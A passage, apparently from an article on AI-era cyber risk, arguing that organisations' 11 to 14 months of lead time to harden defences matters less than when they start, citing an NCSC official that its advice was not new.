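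In cyber, the 11 to 14 months for outside defenders look more generous. In that time, an organisation can remove unnecessary internet connections, add stronger logins and rehearse its response to an attack. But the organisations that take years to adopt AI also take years to replace old equipment, and an attacker needs to find only one that is behind.

More warning may not help these organisations much either. In December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged that none of the agency's recommendations were new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Companies had known for years about default passwords, exposed systems and missing patches, but many had not dealt with them. So far, their lead time has depended more on when they decide to start than on how long the work takes.
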